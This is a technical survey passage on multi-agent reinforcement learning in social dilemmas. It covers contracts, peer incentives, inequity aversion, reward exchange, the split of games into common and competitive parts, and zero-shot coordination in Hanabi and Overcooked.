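Unlike LOLA, this method doesn't need the co-player's parameters. In a two-player version of Clean Up, learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group earned more than agents trained with earlier methods, divided the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often. They still took advantage of naive co-players by getting them to do more of the cleaning.

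Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, dropped the special learning rule. They trained agents that remembered the whole game on 100-round repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The co-player was another learning agent in half of the games and a fixed, randomly chosen policy that reacted only to the previous round in the rest. Agents did not know at the start which kind they faced, so they had to work it out and adapt during the game. Adapting made them vulnerable to extortion, and the learners' attempts to extort each other again led to cooperation. This happened with both an ordinary actor-critic method and a new one.

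The agents defected when Weis and colleagues told them whom they were facing, and also when their only co-player was another learner. The cooperation therefore depended on how the researchers set up the training games. A developer can set up training this way for its own agents, but it can't make a rival train with the same mixture of co-players. The experiments also used only the two-player prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious outcome to aim for.

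*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) influences co-players' beliefs rather than their parameter updates. The method improved behaviour in controlled mixed-motive games but was sensitive to its settings in games with hidden roles. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) has the agent model its co-player and aims to sustain cooperation without altering rewards or letting agents choose their partners.

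Reciprocity is also limited because an agent can't return a favour it didn't notice. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards built a task in which two agents share one key. Each gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors open. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other left it there. An agent loses nothing by leaving the key after using it, so self-interest doesn't stop it from sharing. Yet every algorithm in the first tests opened both doors less often than random agents did. Simple policy-gradient agents succeeded once they could see their own last action. A correction inspired by LOLA then made their learning more consistent, without using the other agent's policy.

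### Binding contracts

A contract changes the learners' payoffs without changing the learners themselves. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that a defector must pay the co-player 2. A player who exploits a cooperator then earns 4 − 2 = 2 instead of 4, and the cooperator earns 2 instead of 0. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each gets 1. With this payment, or any other above 1, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the co-player does. Both would sign, since they can expect 3 each with the contract and 1 each without it.

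In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) proved a general result of this kind for Markov games in which every agent sees the full state. If the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent would have a reason to change its policy at any later point in the game, which rules out threats that agents wouldn't carry out. This result is much stronger than what repetition achieves, because mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

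Contracts suit agents with different owners because each owner can decide whether to sign. But someone must be able to verify what happened and enforce the payments, and the payments must be worth something to the owners. A payment that only changes a number in a training program does not compensate a farmer whose plants have been stripped. The owners may also disagree about the terms. If the contract also had the second player pay 1 to the first, the first would get 4 and the second 2 when both cooperate, and each would still do better than under mutual defection.

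### Incentives between peers

Peer incentives let agents reward or penalize one another directly. Under "gifting", an agent can take an extra action that rewards another agent. In LIO, each agent learns which incentives to offer. In MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed size x. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) works out how large these tokens must be. In the prisoner's dilemma, MATE raises the reward for mutual cooperation (R) by 2x, adds x to an exploited player's reward (S) and subtracts x from the exploiter's (T). Cooperation then requires that x be at least P − S, where P is the reward for mutual defection, and at least (T − R)/3. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, x must be at least 1. If all four rewards become ten times larger, the dilemma is the same but x must be at least 10.

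Altmann and colleagues therefore proposed DRIVE, which uses the agents' rewards to set the size of the incentive. An agent whose result is at least as good as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The first agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If a defector reports 4 to an exploited neighbour that averages 0, the difference is −4. The defector's reward falls to 0 and the neighbour's rises to 4, so in effect they swap rewards. This makes cooperation the better choice whatever the size of the payoffs. When an agent has several neighbours, the most exploited one determines the penalty, so the penalty doesn't shrink as the group grows.

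The researchers compared these methods in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and a version of Harvest with twelve. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE reached similarly high levels of cooperation in the Coin Game and Harvest. The researchers then made the scale of the rewards grow, shrink, jump or oscillate during training. MATE's cooperation dropped in nearly every case, sometimes below that of naive learners. LIO handled the changes only in the four-agent Coin Game. DRIVE was largely unaffected, apart from brief dips when the oscillating rewards came close to zero.

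DRIVE depends on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a false reply could impose an unjustified penalty, and that the agents revert to ordinary learners if nobody takes part. They argue that a defector gains no stable advantage by withholding its reports, because it also loses the benefits of the exchange. When each agent has a separate owner, that argument holds only if the adjustments are real transfers. If they exist only inside the learning algorithm, the owner of a defecting robot keeps the extra fruit and would do better to remove DRIVE from the robot's training.

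### Inequity aversion

Other methods change the reward inside the agent without any exchange between agents. Hughes and colleagues gave their agents an aversion to inequality, using a formula from behavioural economics. In a game with N players, agent i maximizes

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is the reward from the game and the sums run over the co-players j. The α term penalizes having less than others, which one might call envy, and the β term penalizes having more, or guilt. Rewards in longer games arrive at different moments, so the agents compare smoothed totals of recent rewards.

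In the prisoner's dilemma, guilt lowers the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 4 to 4 − 4β. Greed disappears once β exceeds 1/4. Envy lowers the reward for being exploited from 0 to −4α, which makes fear worse. The table compares the row player's rewards under several schemes:

| | Both cooperate | Only the co-player defects | Only the row player defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
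| **Original game** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| **Contract with a payment of 2** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **MATE, x = 2** | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **DRIVE** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Inequity aversion, α = 5, β = 0.05** | 3 | −20 | 3.8 | 1 |
| **Inequity aversion, α = 5, β = 0.5** | 3 | −20 | 2 | 1 |

The game becomes a Stag Hunt with a β of 0.5 but remains a prisoner's dilemma with a β of 0.05. In their comparison, Altmann and colleagues used a payoff table where β must exceed 1/3 for this change to happen. They set α to 5 and β to 0.05, so it isn't surprising that the inequity-averse agents failed to cooperate.

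Hughes and colleagues had more success in longer games, where agents have other ways to respond to inequality. Guilt helped in Clean Up because it lowers the reward of an agent that gets ahead by eating apples while others clean. Envy helped in Harvest, where agents could fine each other. An envious agent has a reason to fine one that takes too much, and the fines make overharvesting less attractive.

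*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) combines a preference for fairness with one for others' gains, which is modelled on what psychologists call social value orientation. Its agents compare expected future returns rather than rewards already received. In Clean Up and Harvest, they earned more in total and shared it more equally than either ordinary or inequity-averse learners. Concern for others' gains mainly encouraged agents to contribute, and concern for fairness encouraged them to do so mutually.

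### Social influence

An agent can also receive an extra reward for affecting what others do. Jaques and colleagues compare the probabilities of a co-player's actions, given what the agent did, with the average of those probabilities over everything the agent might have done. The reward grows with the difference. As in COMA, the calculation involves actions the agent didn't take, but it measures the effect on the co-player's behaviour rather than on the team's return. Jaques and colleagues tested the method in Clean Up and Harvest, and Wei and colleagues describe the outcome as better coordination and meaningful communication between agents.

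The formula doesn't measure whether the influence is good for the co-player. A robot that scares another away from the fruit influences it, and an extorter has a great deal of influence. In a single simultaneous round of the prisoner's dilemma, influence is zero because neither player sees the other's move before choosing. Social influence is therefore better suited to helping agents coordinate than to removing a reason to defect.

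### Has the designer removed the conflict?

If a designer has to rewrite the agents' rewards to make them cooperate, the conflict is arguably gone. An agent with β = 0.5 gets 3 for cooperating with a cooperator and 2 for exploiting it, so it gives up nothing by cooperating. Altmann and colleagues describe their adjustment of payoffs as "standard reward-design practice". Some recent work goes further and derives the reward from the group result the designer wants. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) rank whole episodes of Harvest by a measure such as equality or sustainability, train a model to predict rewards that fit the ranking, and give those rewards to the agents. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) rank episodes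 by how well a group withstands disruptions. A mixture of the learned reward and the agents' individual rewards worked best, with fewer collapses of the shared resource. In both studies, someone decided what was good for the group and had the power to set every agent's reward accordingly.

An agent that dislikes inequality still maximizes its own reward, which is all "self-interested" means in this literature. The agents learn separately, their rewards still differ, and the game is the same, so an apple that one agent eats is still unavailable to the others. People also care about fairness, and two fair-minded neighbours who share a well can still have a conflict to resolve. If the aim is to understand how people cooperate, giving agents such preferences is a reasonable model rather than a way around the problem.

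Each answer is correct about a different set of rewards. The conflict is gone, or at least smaller, in the rewards that the agents maximize, but it remains in the payoffs that their owners receive. When agents have different owners, what matters is whether each owner would choose the altered reward based on the original payoffs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, whether self-interested owners would keep agents with altered rewards depends on the alteration. An agent rewarded with the total of both players' rewards always cooperates, so either owner would gain by switching to an ordinary agent, and the arrangement would need enforcement to last. An inequity-averse agent with a β above 1/4 cooperates if it expects the co-player to cooperate and defects if it expects defection. If two such agents were cooperating and one owner switched to an ordinary agent, that owner's payoff would therefore fall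 from 3 to 1 once the agents had adapted to each other. Both owners could thus choose inequity aversion out of self-interest, provided the agents adapt before one of them loses much. Even so, two inequity-averse agents may settle on mutual defection.

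## How much reward must be shared to remove a dilemma

A designer can give an agent a mixture of rewards in which a co-player's reward counts, but for less than the agent's own. Individual rewards and a shared reward are then two points on one scale, and researchers can measure how far a group has to move along it before a dilemma disappears. Pant and Yu (2026) built 20 test environments around this idea in *Coopetition-Gym v1*. They keep a game's payoffs separate from the rewards that agents train on, so the same payoffs can be used with private, partly combined or fully cooperative rewards.

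### Reward exchange

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, define a simple mixture called reward exchange. Before the game starts, all n agents commit to keeping a fraction s of whatever they earn and dividing the rest equally among their co-players. If rᵢ is agent i's reward from the game, the agent ends up with

rᵢ′ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) Σⱼ rⱼ,

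where the sum runs over the co-players j. At s = 1, each agent keeps everything. At s = 1/n, every agent receives the average of all the rewards, which is a shared reward. The total is the same for every s, because the exchange only moves reward between agents.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, the row player receives:

| Fraction kept | Both cooperate | Only the co-player defects | Only the row player defects | Both defect |
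|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| **0.9** | 3 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 1 |
| **3/4** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **1/2** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **any s** | 3 | 4(1 − s) | 4s | 1 |

A player that cooperates gives up a reward of 1, of which it would have kept a share s, and adds 3 to its co-player's reward, of which it receives a share 1 − s. Its net gain is 3(1 − s) − s = 3 − 4s, whatever the co-player does. The player therefore strictly prefers to cooperate when s is below 3/4 and is indifferent when s is exactly 3/4. At s = 1/2, both players receive 3 if both cooperate, 2 if only one does, and 1 if neither does, so they rank the outcomes in the same order.

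Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level as the largest fraction of their own reward that agents can keep while cooperation is still the better choice whatever their co-players do. In a two-player game where defecting gains a player G and costs the other L, this level is L/(G + L). In the prisoner's dilemma, G is 1 and L is 3, so the level is 3/4. In Chicken, defecting against a cooperator gains 1 and costs the other driver 2, so the level is 2/3. The level is also 2/3 in the Stag Hunt, because a hunter who switches to hares when the other is already hunting them gains 1 and costs the other 2.

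By this measure the Stag Hunt needs more sharing than the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperation has to be worthwhile even against a defector. Two hunters who trust each other need no sharing at all, so a low self-interest level doesn't mean that agents will fail to cooperate without an exchange.

Sharing can benefit the giver even if the other player shares nothing. Suppose the row player commits to giving the column player 40% of its reward, and then defects. The column player gets 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 by cooperating and 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 by defecting, so it cooperates. The row player keeps 2.4. Both get more than the 1 they would have had without the commitment.

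Owners don't always have a reason to agree to the exchange, though. In Chicken, an owner who is confident that the other driver will swerve expects 4 from driving straight but only 3 under the exchange. Willis and colleagues also assume that the agents can make binding commitments and that a unit of reward is worth the same to everyone. If the exchange exists only inside a training program, an outsider that never joined can exploit the agents trained there.

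The smallest sufficient transfer may also seem unfair to one player. In a variant of the game, the row player's payoffs are three times as large, so mutual cooperation gives the row player 9 and the column player 3. The smallest transfer that removes this dilemma leaves both with 6, and the row player could object that it earned three quarters of the total.

### The common part and the competitive part

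Write A for the row player's payoffs and B for the column player's. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that every two-player game is the sum of a team game, in which both players receive (A + B)/2, and a zero-sum game, in which the row player receives (A − B)/2 and the column player receives the negative of that. Only one such split exists for each game. For the prisoner's dilemma, the row player's payoffs divide as follows:

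| | Both cooperate | Only the co-player defects | Only the row player defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Common part, (A + B)/2** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Competitive part, (A − B)/2** | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Sum** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Cooperating always earns the row player 1 point more than defecting in the common part, but 2 points less in the competitive part. The loss is larger than the gain, so the player defects.

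With reward exchange, the row player receives

sA + (1 − s)B = (A + B)/2 + (2s − 1)(A − B)/2.

The exchange does not change the common part and multiplies the competitive part by 2s − 1. At s = 3/4 the multiplier is 1/2, so the advantage of defecting in the competitive part falls from 2 to 1 and equals the advantage of cooperating in the common part. The dilemma therefore disappears while half of the competitive part remains. Fully sharing the reward, at s = 1/2, removes the rest. Below 1/2 the multiplier is negative, and at s = 0 the players have swapped rewards, so each receives only the other's reward.

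The split also shows a limit of sharing rewards. In the climbing game, both agents always receive the same reward, so the game has no competitive part and exchanging rewards changes nothing. The agents can still settle on a reward of 7 when they could get 11.

*Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010), an early draft on the same decomposition, notes that the decomposition extends easily to more players. With n agents, the common part is the average reward r̄, the competitive part is rᵢ − r̄, and reward exchange multiplies the competitive part by (ns − 1)/(n − 1).

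Kalai and Kalai instead used the split to work out what one player should pay another. In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1. If each chooses alone, both go to the beach, share the customers equally and earn $300 and $100. Their combined earnings would be highest, at $680, if the second vendor went to the airport. The best outcome of the common part gives each vendor $340, and the value of the competitive part is $100 in the first vendor's favour, so they should end up with $440 and $240. The first vendor therefore pays the second $160 to stay away from the beach. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) shows that all the major bargaining and arbitration solutions agree for two-player games of this kind, provided the players can make side payments.

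### Larger groups

In the five-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating still lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the others' rewards by 3 in total, but a player that keeps a share s of its own reward receives only (1 − s)/4 of each co-player's. Cooperating is a best reply if 3(1 − s)/4 ≥ s, so the largest share a player can keep falls from 3/4 in the two-player game to 3/7. With n players and the same total benefit of 3, the limit is 3/(n + 2), which is 1/3 for seven players and about 0.03 for a hundred.

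Those figures make large groups look harder to align than they are. One can also describe an exchange by the weight an agent gives a co-player's reward relative to its own, which is (1 − s)/((n − 1)s). Cooperating costs the agent 1 and brings the others 3 in total, so it is worthwhile once this weight reaches 1/3, whatever the size of the group. Agents in a larger group keep less of their own reward because they share it with more co-players, not because they need to give each one more weight.

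When each agent's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, giving every other agent an equal share transfers more reward than necessary. Willis and colleagues show that each agent can keep 3/4 of its reward, however large the group, if it passes the remaining quarter to the agent whose cooperation benefits it. With equal shares, three such agents could keep only 3/5 each. For an arbitrary game, a standard optimization program can find the smallest transfers that remove the dilemma, but its running time roughly triples with each added player. A game with seventeen players took 86 seconds on a laptop.

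Equal exchange also can't assign roles to agents. In one three-player game that Willis and colleagues describe, the total reward is 6 if everyone cooperates and 7 if exactly one player defects. When all three players keep 3/5 of their own rewards, any outcome with exactly one defector is an equilibrium, but the rewards don't determine which player should defect.

### Estimating the self-interest level by training

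For a game like Clean Up, nobody can read the self-interest level off a payoff table. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents instead:

1. They trained agents on individual rewards, adding players one at a time until the group was complete.
2. They continued training from the resulting policies while lowering s in steps, down to 1/n. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes, and they repeated the whole procedure five times.
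3. They found the value of s with the highest average collective return.
4. They took the largest s whose collective return was not significantly worse.

The starting point is deliberately unfavourable because the agents already exploit each other. If they switch to cooperation at some value of s, selfish play is probably no longer stable at that value.

These are the average collective returns near the threshold, with seven agents in each game:

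| Fraction kept | Weight on each co-player's reward | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.2 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | – | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level of Commons Harvest between 0.29 and 0.33, close to the 1/3 of the seven-player prisoner's dilemma. For Clean Up they estimate 0.25 to 0.29. This estimate is less secure, because they counted a result as worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the p-value for s = 0.29 was 0.06. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, both games would fall in the same range. In either game, agents have to share much of their reward, but they can keep well over the 0.14 that each of seven agents keeps when reward is fully shared.

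Reward exchange changed how the agents in Clean Up divided the work. With individual rewards, three of them cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left for the orchard as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when the apples ran out. After training with exchange, one of the three cleaned full time. It picked no apples, and all its reward came from its share of the other agents' rewards.

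Willis and colleagues also tested agents that had previously only played alone. These learned to cooperate even at values of s slightly above the estimated level, though more slowly. Escaping established selfish play therefore seems to take more sharing than preventing it. In both games, agents trained at the self-interest level also earned more than agents with a fully shared reward. The researchers suggest that credit assignment was easier for agents that kept more of their own reward.

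The seven agents in Commons Harvest earned less in total than one agent harvesting alone, however much reward they shared. Even with fully shared reward, the group would have earned more if six of its members had stayed idle.

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, exchange didn't help. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 divided among all five agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a self-interested agent does better in the long run by eating green ones. Agents trained from scratch ate almost only red mushrooms, which looked selfish, but they did so because they hadn't learned that eating green ones was in their own interest. Agents that met their co-players one at a time did learn this.

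### Nine games at five levels of sharing

Guo and colleagues tested reward exchange on all nine games in *SocialJax*. Their agents learned with independent proximal policy optimization (IPPO), a policy-gradient method in which each agent learns from its own observations and rewards, and a limit on each update keeps the policy from changing too abruptly. The researchers set the weight on each co-player's reward to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A weight of 0 means individual rewards and a weight of 1 means a common reward. In a seven-agent game, a weight of 0.5 means that each agent keeps a quarter of its reward. The average returns were:

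| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coins** | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| **Coop Mining** | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| **Mushrooms** | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena** | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |
| **Commons Harvest, open field** | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| **Commons Harvest, closed rooms** | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| **Commons Harvest, partnership** | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
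| **Clean Up** | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| **Gift Refinement** | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Some sharing helped in every game, but the amount required varied. In several games the payoffs explain the difference. In Coins, an agent that takes a coin of the co-player's colour gains 1 and the co-player loses 2, so the agent stops benefiting at a weight of 1/2, which is also where the returns level off. In Coop Mining, an agent can dig up iron alone for a reward of 1, or mine gold with one to three others for a reward of 8 each. Agents already gain a lot from helping, so a weight of 0.25 was enough.

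In Clean Up, sharing reward raised the return up to a point, then lowered it. With individual rewards, the agents earned nothing, because cleaning gives the cleaner no reward. They earned 1,260 at a weight of 0.25 and 1,780 at 0.5, by which point cleaning had become worthwhile. Sharing more reduced the return to 970, a drop that Guo and colleagues attribute to poor credit assignment and lazy agents. The arithmetic supports the first explanation. When the weight rises from 0.5 to 1, an apple that an agent picks itself still counts as 1, but the random variation from its six co-players' apples doubles. The agent therefore needs about four times as many attempts to detect the effect of its own picking.

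The exact peak is uncertain. The standard deviation was 340 at a weight of 0.5 and 410 at 0.75, so the order of those two results could be due to chance. The gap between 1,780 and 970 is less likely to be. At the best weight, each agent keeps a quarter of its own reward, which is the lower end of the range that Willis and colleagues estimated for their version of Clean Up.

In Gift Refinement, by contrast, returns kept rising until the reward was fully shared. Agents collect tokens worth 1 each. An agent that gives a token away turns it into three for the recipient, who can triple them once more by passing them on. Guo and colleagues conclude that the temptation to free-ride is especially strong here, but temptation alone doesn't explain the results. With a single gift, the giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, exactly as in the running prisoner's dilemma, so a weight just above 1/3 should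 make giving worthwhile. Yet at a weight of 0.5 the agents earned only 299, compared with 505 when they shared everything. The recipient benefits only later, when it uses the tokens or passes them on, and a higher weight may be needed to make such a distant reward noticeable to a learner.

Guo and colleagues also list open-field Commons Harvest as a game that requires a common reward, but it qualifies only narrowly. They look for the smallest weight that achieves at least 95% of the best return, and the return of 393 is 94% of the best, 420. The large improvement came between weights of 0.25 and 0.5, which fits the 0.33 to 0.4 that Willis and colleagues' estimate implies.

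The Mushrooms result seems to contradict the finding that exchange made no difference in Externality Mushrooms. But the two versions have different growth rules, and Willis and colleagues had already trained their agents to eat green mushrooms by gradually adding players. Agents without that training may gain more from sharing, because it immediately rewards them for eating green mushrooms, and they would otherwise have to discover that doing so benefits them.

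*SocialJax* also includes agents with a social value orientation, a preference about how reward is divided. Each agent has a target angle and loses more reward the further the actual angle is from it. The actual angle is arctan(r̄₋ᵢ/rᵢ), where r̄₋ᵢ is the co-players' average reward and rᵢ is the agent's own. A target of 90° favours giving everything to others, and 45° favours equality. Returns generally rose with the target angle, but a target of equality was often not enough. In Clean Up, agents earned 51 at 45°, 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°. One reason may be that agents can meet a target of equality by all earning equally little. At 0°, an agent loses reward whenever its co-players earn something, which makes it more competitive than an ordinary self-interested agent. In Coins, such agents earned 12, while agents with individual rewards earned 39.

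### Team spirit

A well-known system used a mixture of this kind years earlier. In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) announced that OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, had begun to beat amateur human teams at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players fight for control of a map. Each network controlled one character, or "hero", and received rewards for things like kills and wealth. A setting called "team spirit", which one can write as τ, determined how much the hero's own reward counted against the average for its team:

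rᵢ′ = (1 − τ)rᵢ + τ r̄.

In the decomposition, this multiplies the competitive part of the rewards within the team by 1 − τ. With five heroes, a team spirit of 0.5 is the same as each hero keeping 60% of its own reward and dividing the rest among the other four. OpenAI raised team spirit from 0 to 1 during training, so the heroes began with individual rewards and ended with a shared one.

The teammates had no real conflict, since a team wins or loses together. Any rivalry over kills or wealth came from the rewards OpenAI had chosen as a guide to good play. Starting with individual rewards probably made it easier for each hero to learn basic skills, after which a shared reward could teach them when to give up personal gains for the team. By the end of such a schedule, a hero loses no reward by helping a teammate, because both receive the same reward. The professional commentator Blitz said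 that the version OpenAI presented in June 2018, well before the end of the project, felt like "five selfless players".

In the same training run, OpenAI removed the competitive part of the rewards within each team and the common part between the two teams. To remove the common part, it subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's own, which was meant to keep the agents from finding situations in which both sides gained. Without that correction, both teams could have scored well by leaving each other alone and collecting gold.

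## Agents trained on a shared reward among unfamiliar partners

Researchers usually test agents with a shared reward alongside the partners they trained with. A high score then shows that the team works well together, but not that any member could work with an unfamiliar partner. Two harvesting robots, for example, may divide a field well only because each has adjusted to the other's behavior over thousands of trials.

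Suppose one of the two robots breaks down. The farmer might replace it with a robot that is also rewarded for the total crop but learned its habits on another farm, or a neighbour might send a robot that is rewarded only for what it picks. The remaining robot could do badly with either, for different reasons.

### Conventions learned in self-play

Teams with a shared reward usually learn by self-play, in which one training run produces all the players and they practise only with each other. Self-play also produced very strong Go programs, which beat people they had never played before. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) suggests that self-play works for Go because the game is competitive. An opponent's unexpected mistake only helps the program, whereas a partner's unexpected move can hurt both players when they share a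 reward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries for a reward of 8, which depends on its human partner making the best choice next. The partner chooses differently, and both get 1.

Agents trained on a shared reward can fail to coordinate with unfamiliar partners even if none of them makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without consulting each other. If they choose the same lever, they receive its value, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair that trains together learns to pull the same one of the nine and earns 1, but a pair from another training run will probably have settled on a different lever. Two agents from separate runs match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. If both had chosen the tenth lever, they would have earned 0.9.

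Choosing a particular lever is a convention, an arbitrary choice that works only if the partner makes it too. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of earning a high shared reward with a new partner without practising together first. The usual test is cross-play, in which researchers pair agents from separate training runs and average their scores.

### Hanabi and Other-Play

Hanabi is a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. The players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, and lose the game if they play three cards out of order. They can see each other's cards but not their own. A player can use a hint to point out, for example, all the blue cards in a partner's hand. Hints are limited, so it helps to give them extra meanings.

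Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a self-play method called SAD, varying the network design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 when paired with each other. In one badly matched pair, an agent gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

Other-Play prevents many such codes from forming. It needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, swapping the colours is one. Self-play looks for a pair of policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected return J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximizes

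the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ is a relabelling chosen at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In practice, each agent sees the game with its own random shuffle of the colours. If one agent's red is the other's blue, "red means discard" can't become a code. In the lever game, the nine levers worth 1 are interchangeable, so any way of choosing among them earns 0.11 on average, and Other-Play selects the lever worth 0.9.

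| Training method | With training partner | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra task in which agents learn to tell whether a card in their own hand is playable. The scores with training partners are almost the same in all four rows, so they don't show which agents work well with unfamiliar partners.

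Other-Play doesn't remove every private code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. The method also requires knowing the game's symmetries in advance.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, so even a good cross-play score didn't guarantee good results with people. *The Convention Gap* (2026) finds the same pattern in earlier studies of Hanabi and Overcooked, including one in which people preferred rule-based partners to trained ones that scored about as well.

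### Unfamiliar situations in Overcooked

Overcooked is a simulated kitchen in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it for a shared reward. Carroll and colleagues built a model of human play from recorded games and paired it with agents trained by self-play. These agents did far worse with the model than with copies of themselves. Agents trained with a separate model of human play did better. The pattern was similar but weaker with real people.

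Agents can score badly with unfamiliar partners even when their conventions don't clash. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) suspected that many agents failed because a new partner's slightly different movements or timing led to situations the agents had never seen. To check, the researchers let agents from different training runs play together, saved positions from those games, and started later training games from those positions. Each agent still trained only with itself, so agents from different runs had no chance to develop conventions together.

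| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Agents never had trouble with unfamiliar partners in two of the kitchens, probably because there are few good ways to work in them. In Forced Coordination, varying the starting positions closed almost the whole gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar positions, which makes it a poor test of coordination. But gaps of 71 and 44 points remained in the last two kitchens, so conventions may still matter there.

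Gessler and colleagues therefore designed kitchens in which one cook has information about the recipe that the other needs. In some, a cook can press a button that shows the recipe, for a small penalty. In others, the cooks must work out what a signal means from whether a delivery succeeds, or from the ingredients the other puts in the pot. Self-play agents invented signals, such as placing an ingredient on a particular counter, that meant nothing to agents from other training runs. Varying the starting positions was no longer enough to make agents work well with unfamiliar partners, and agents trained with Other-Play also did much worse with unfamiliar partners than with familiar ones. Gessler and colleagues thought fundamentally new methods would be needed.

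### Zero-shot coordination in 2026

More capable language models have since closed much of that gap. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, two hours to write a program that plays the game. The agents had to make it work with partners that other agents had written independently. They couldn't see those partners and had to test their programs in self-play, although Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote some alternative partners to practise with. The finished programs ran without the language model.

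The table gives self-play scores followed by cross-play scores in three of the new kitchens. Wrong deliveries cost points, so scores can be negative.

| Method | Button shows the recipe | Feedback on deliveries | Only the partner's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154, −55 | 145, −81 | 172, 36 |
| Other-Play | 122, 4 | 121, −3 | 149, 47 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 138, 137 | 161, 155 | 198, 191 |
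| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 134, 134 | 174, 172 | 200, 196 |

In the kitchen with the button, the programs scored lower than self-play agents when each was paired with its own copies. Using a private signal loses fewer points than pressing the button, but an unfamiliar partner can't use the signal.

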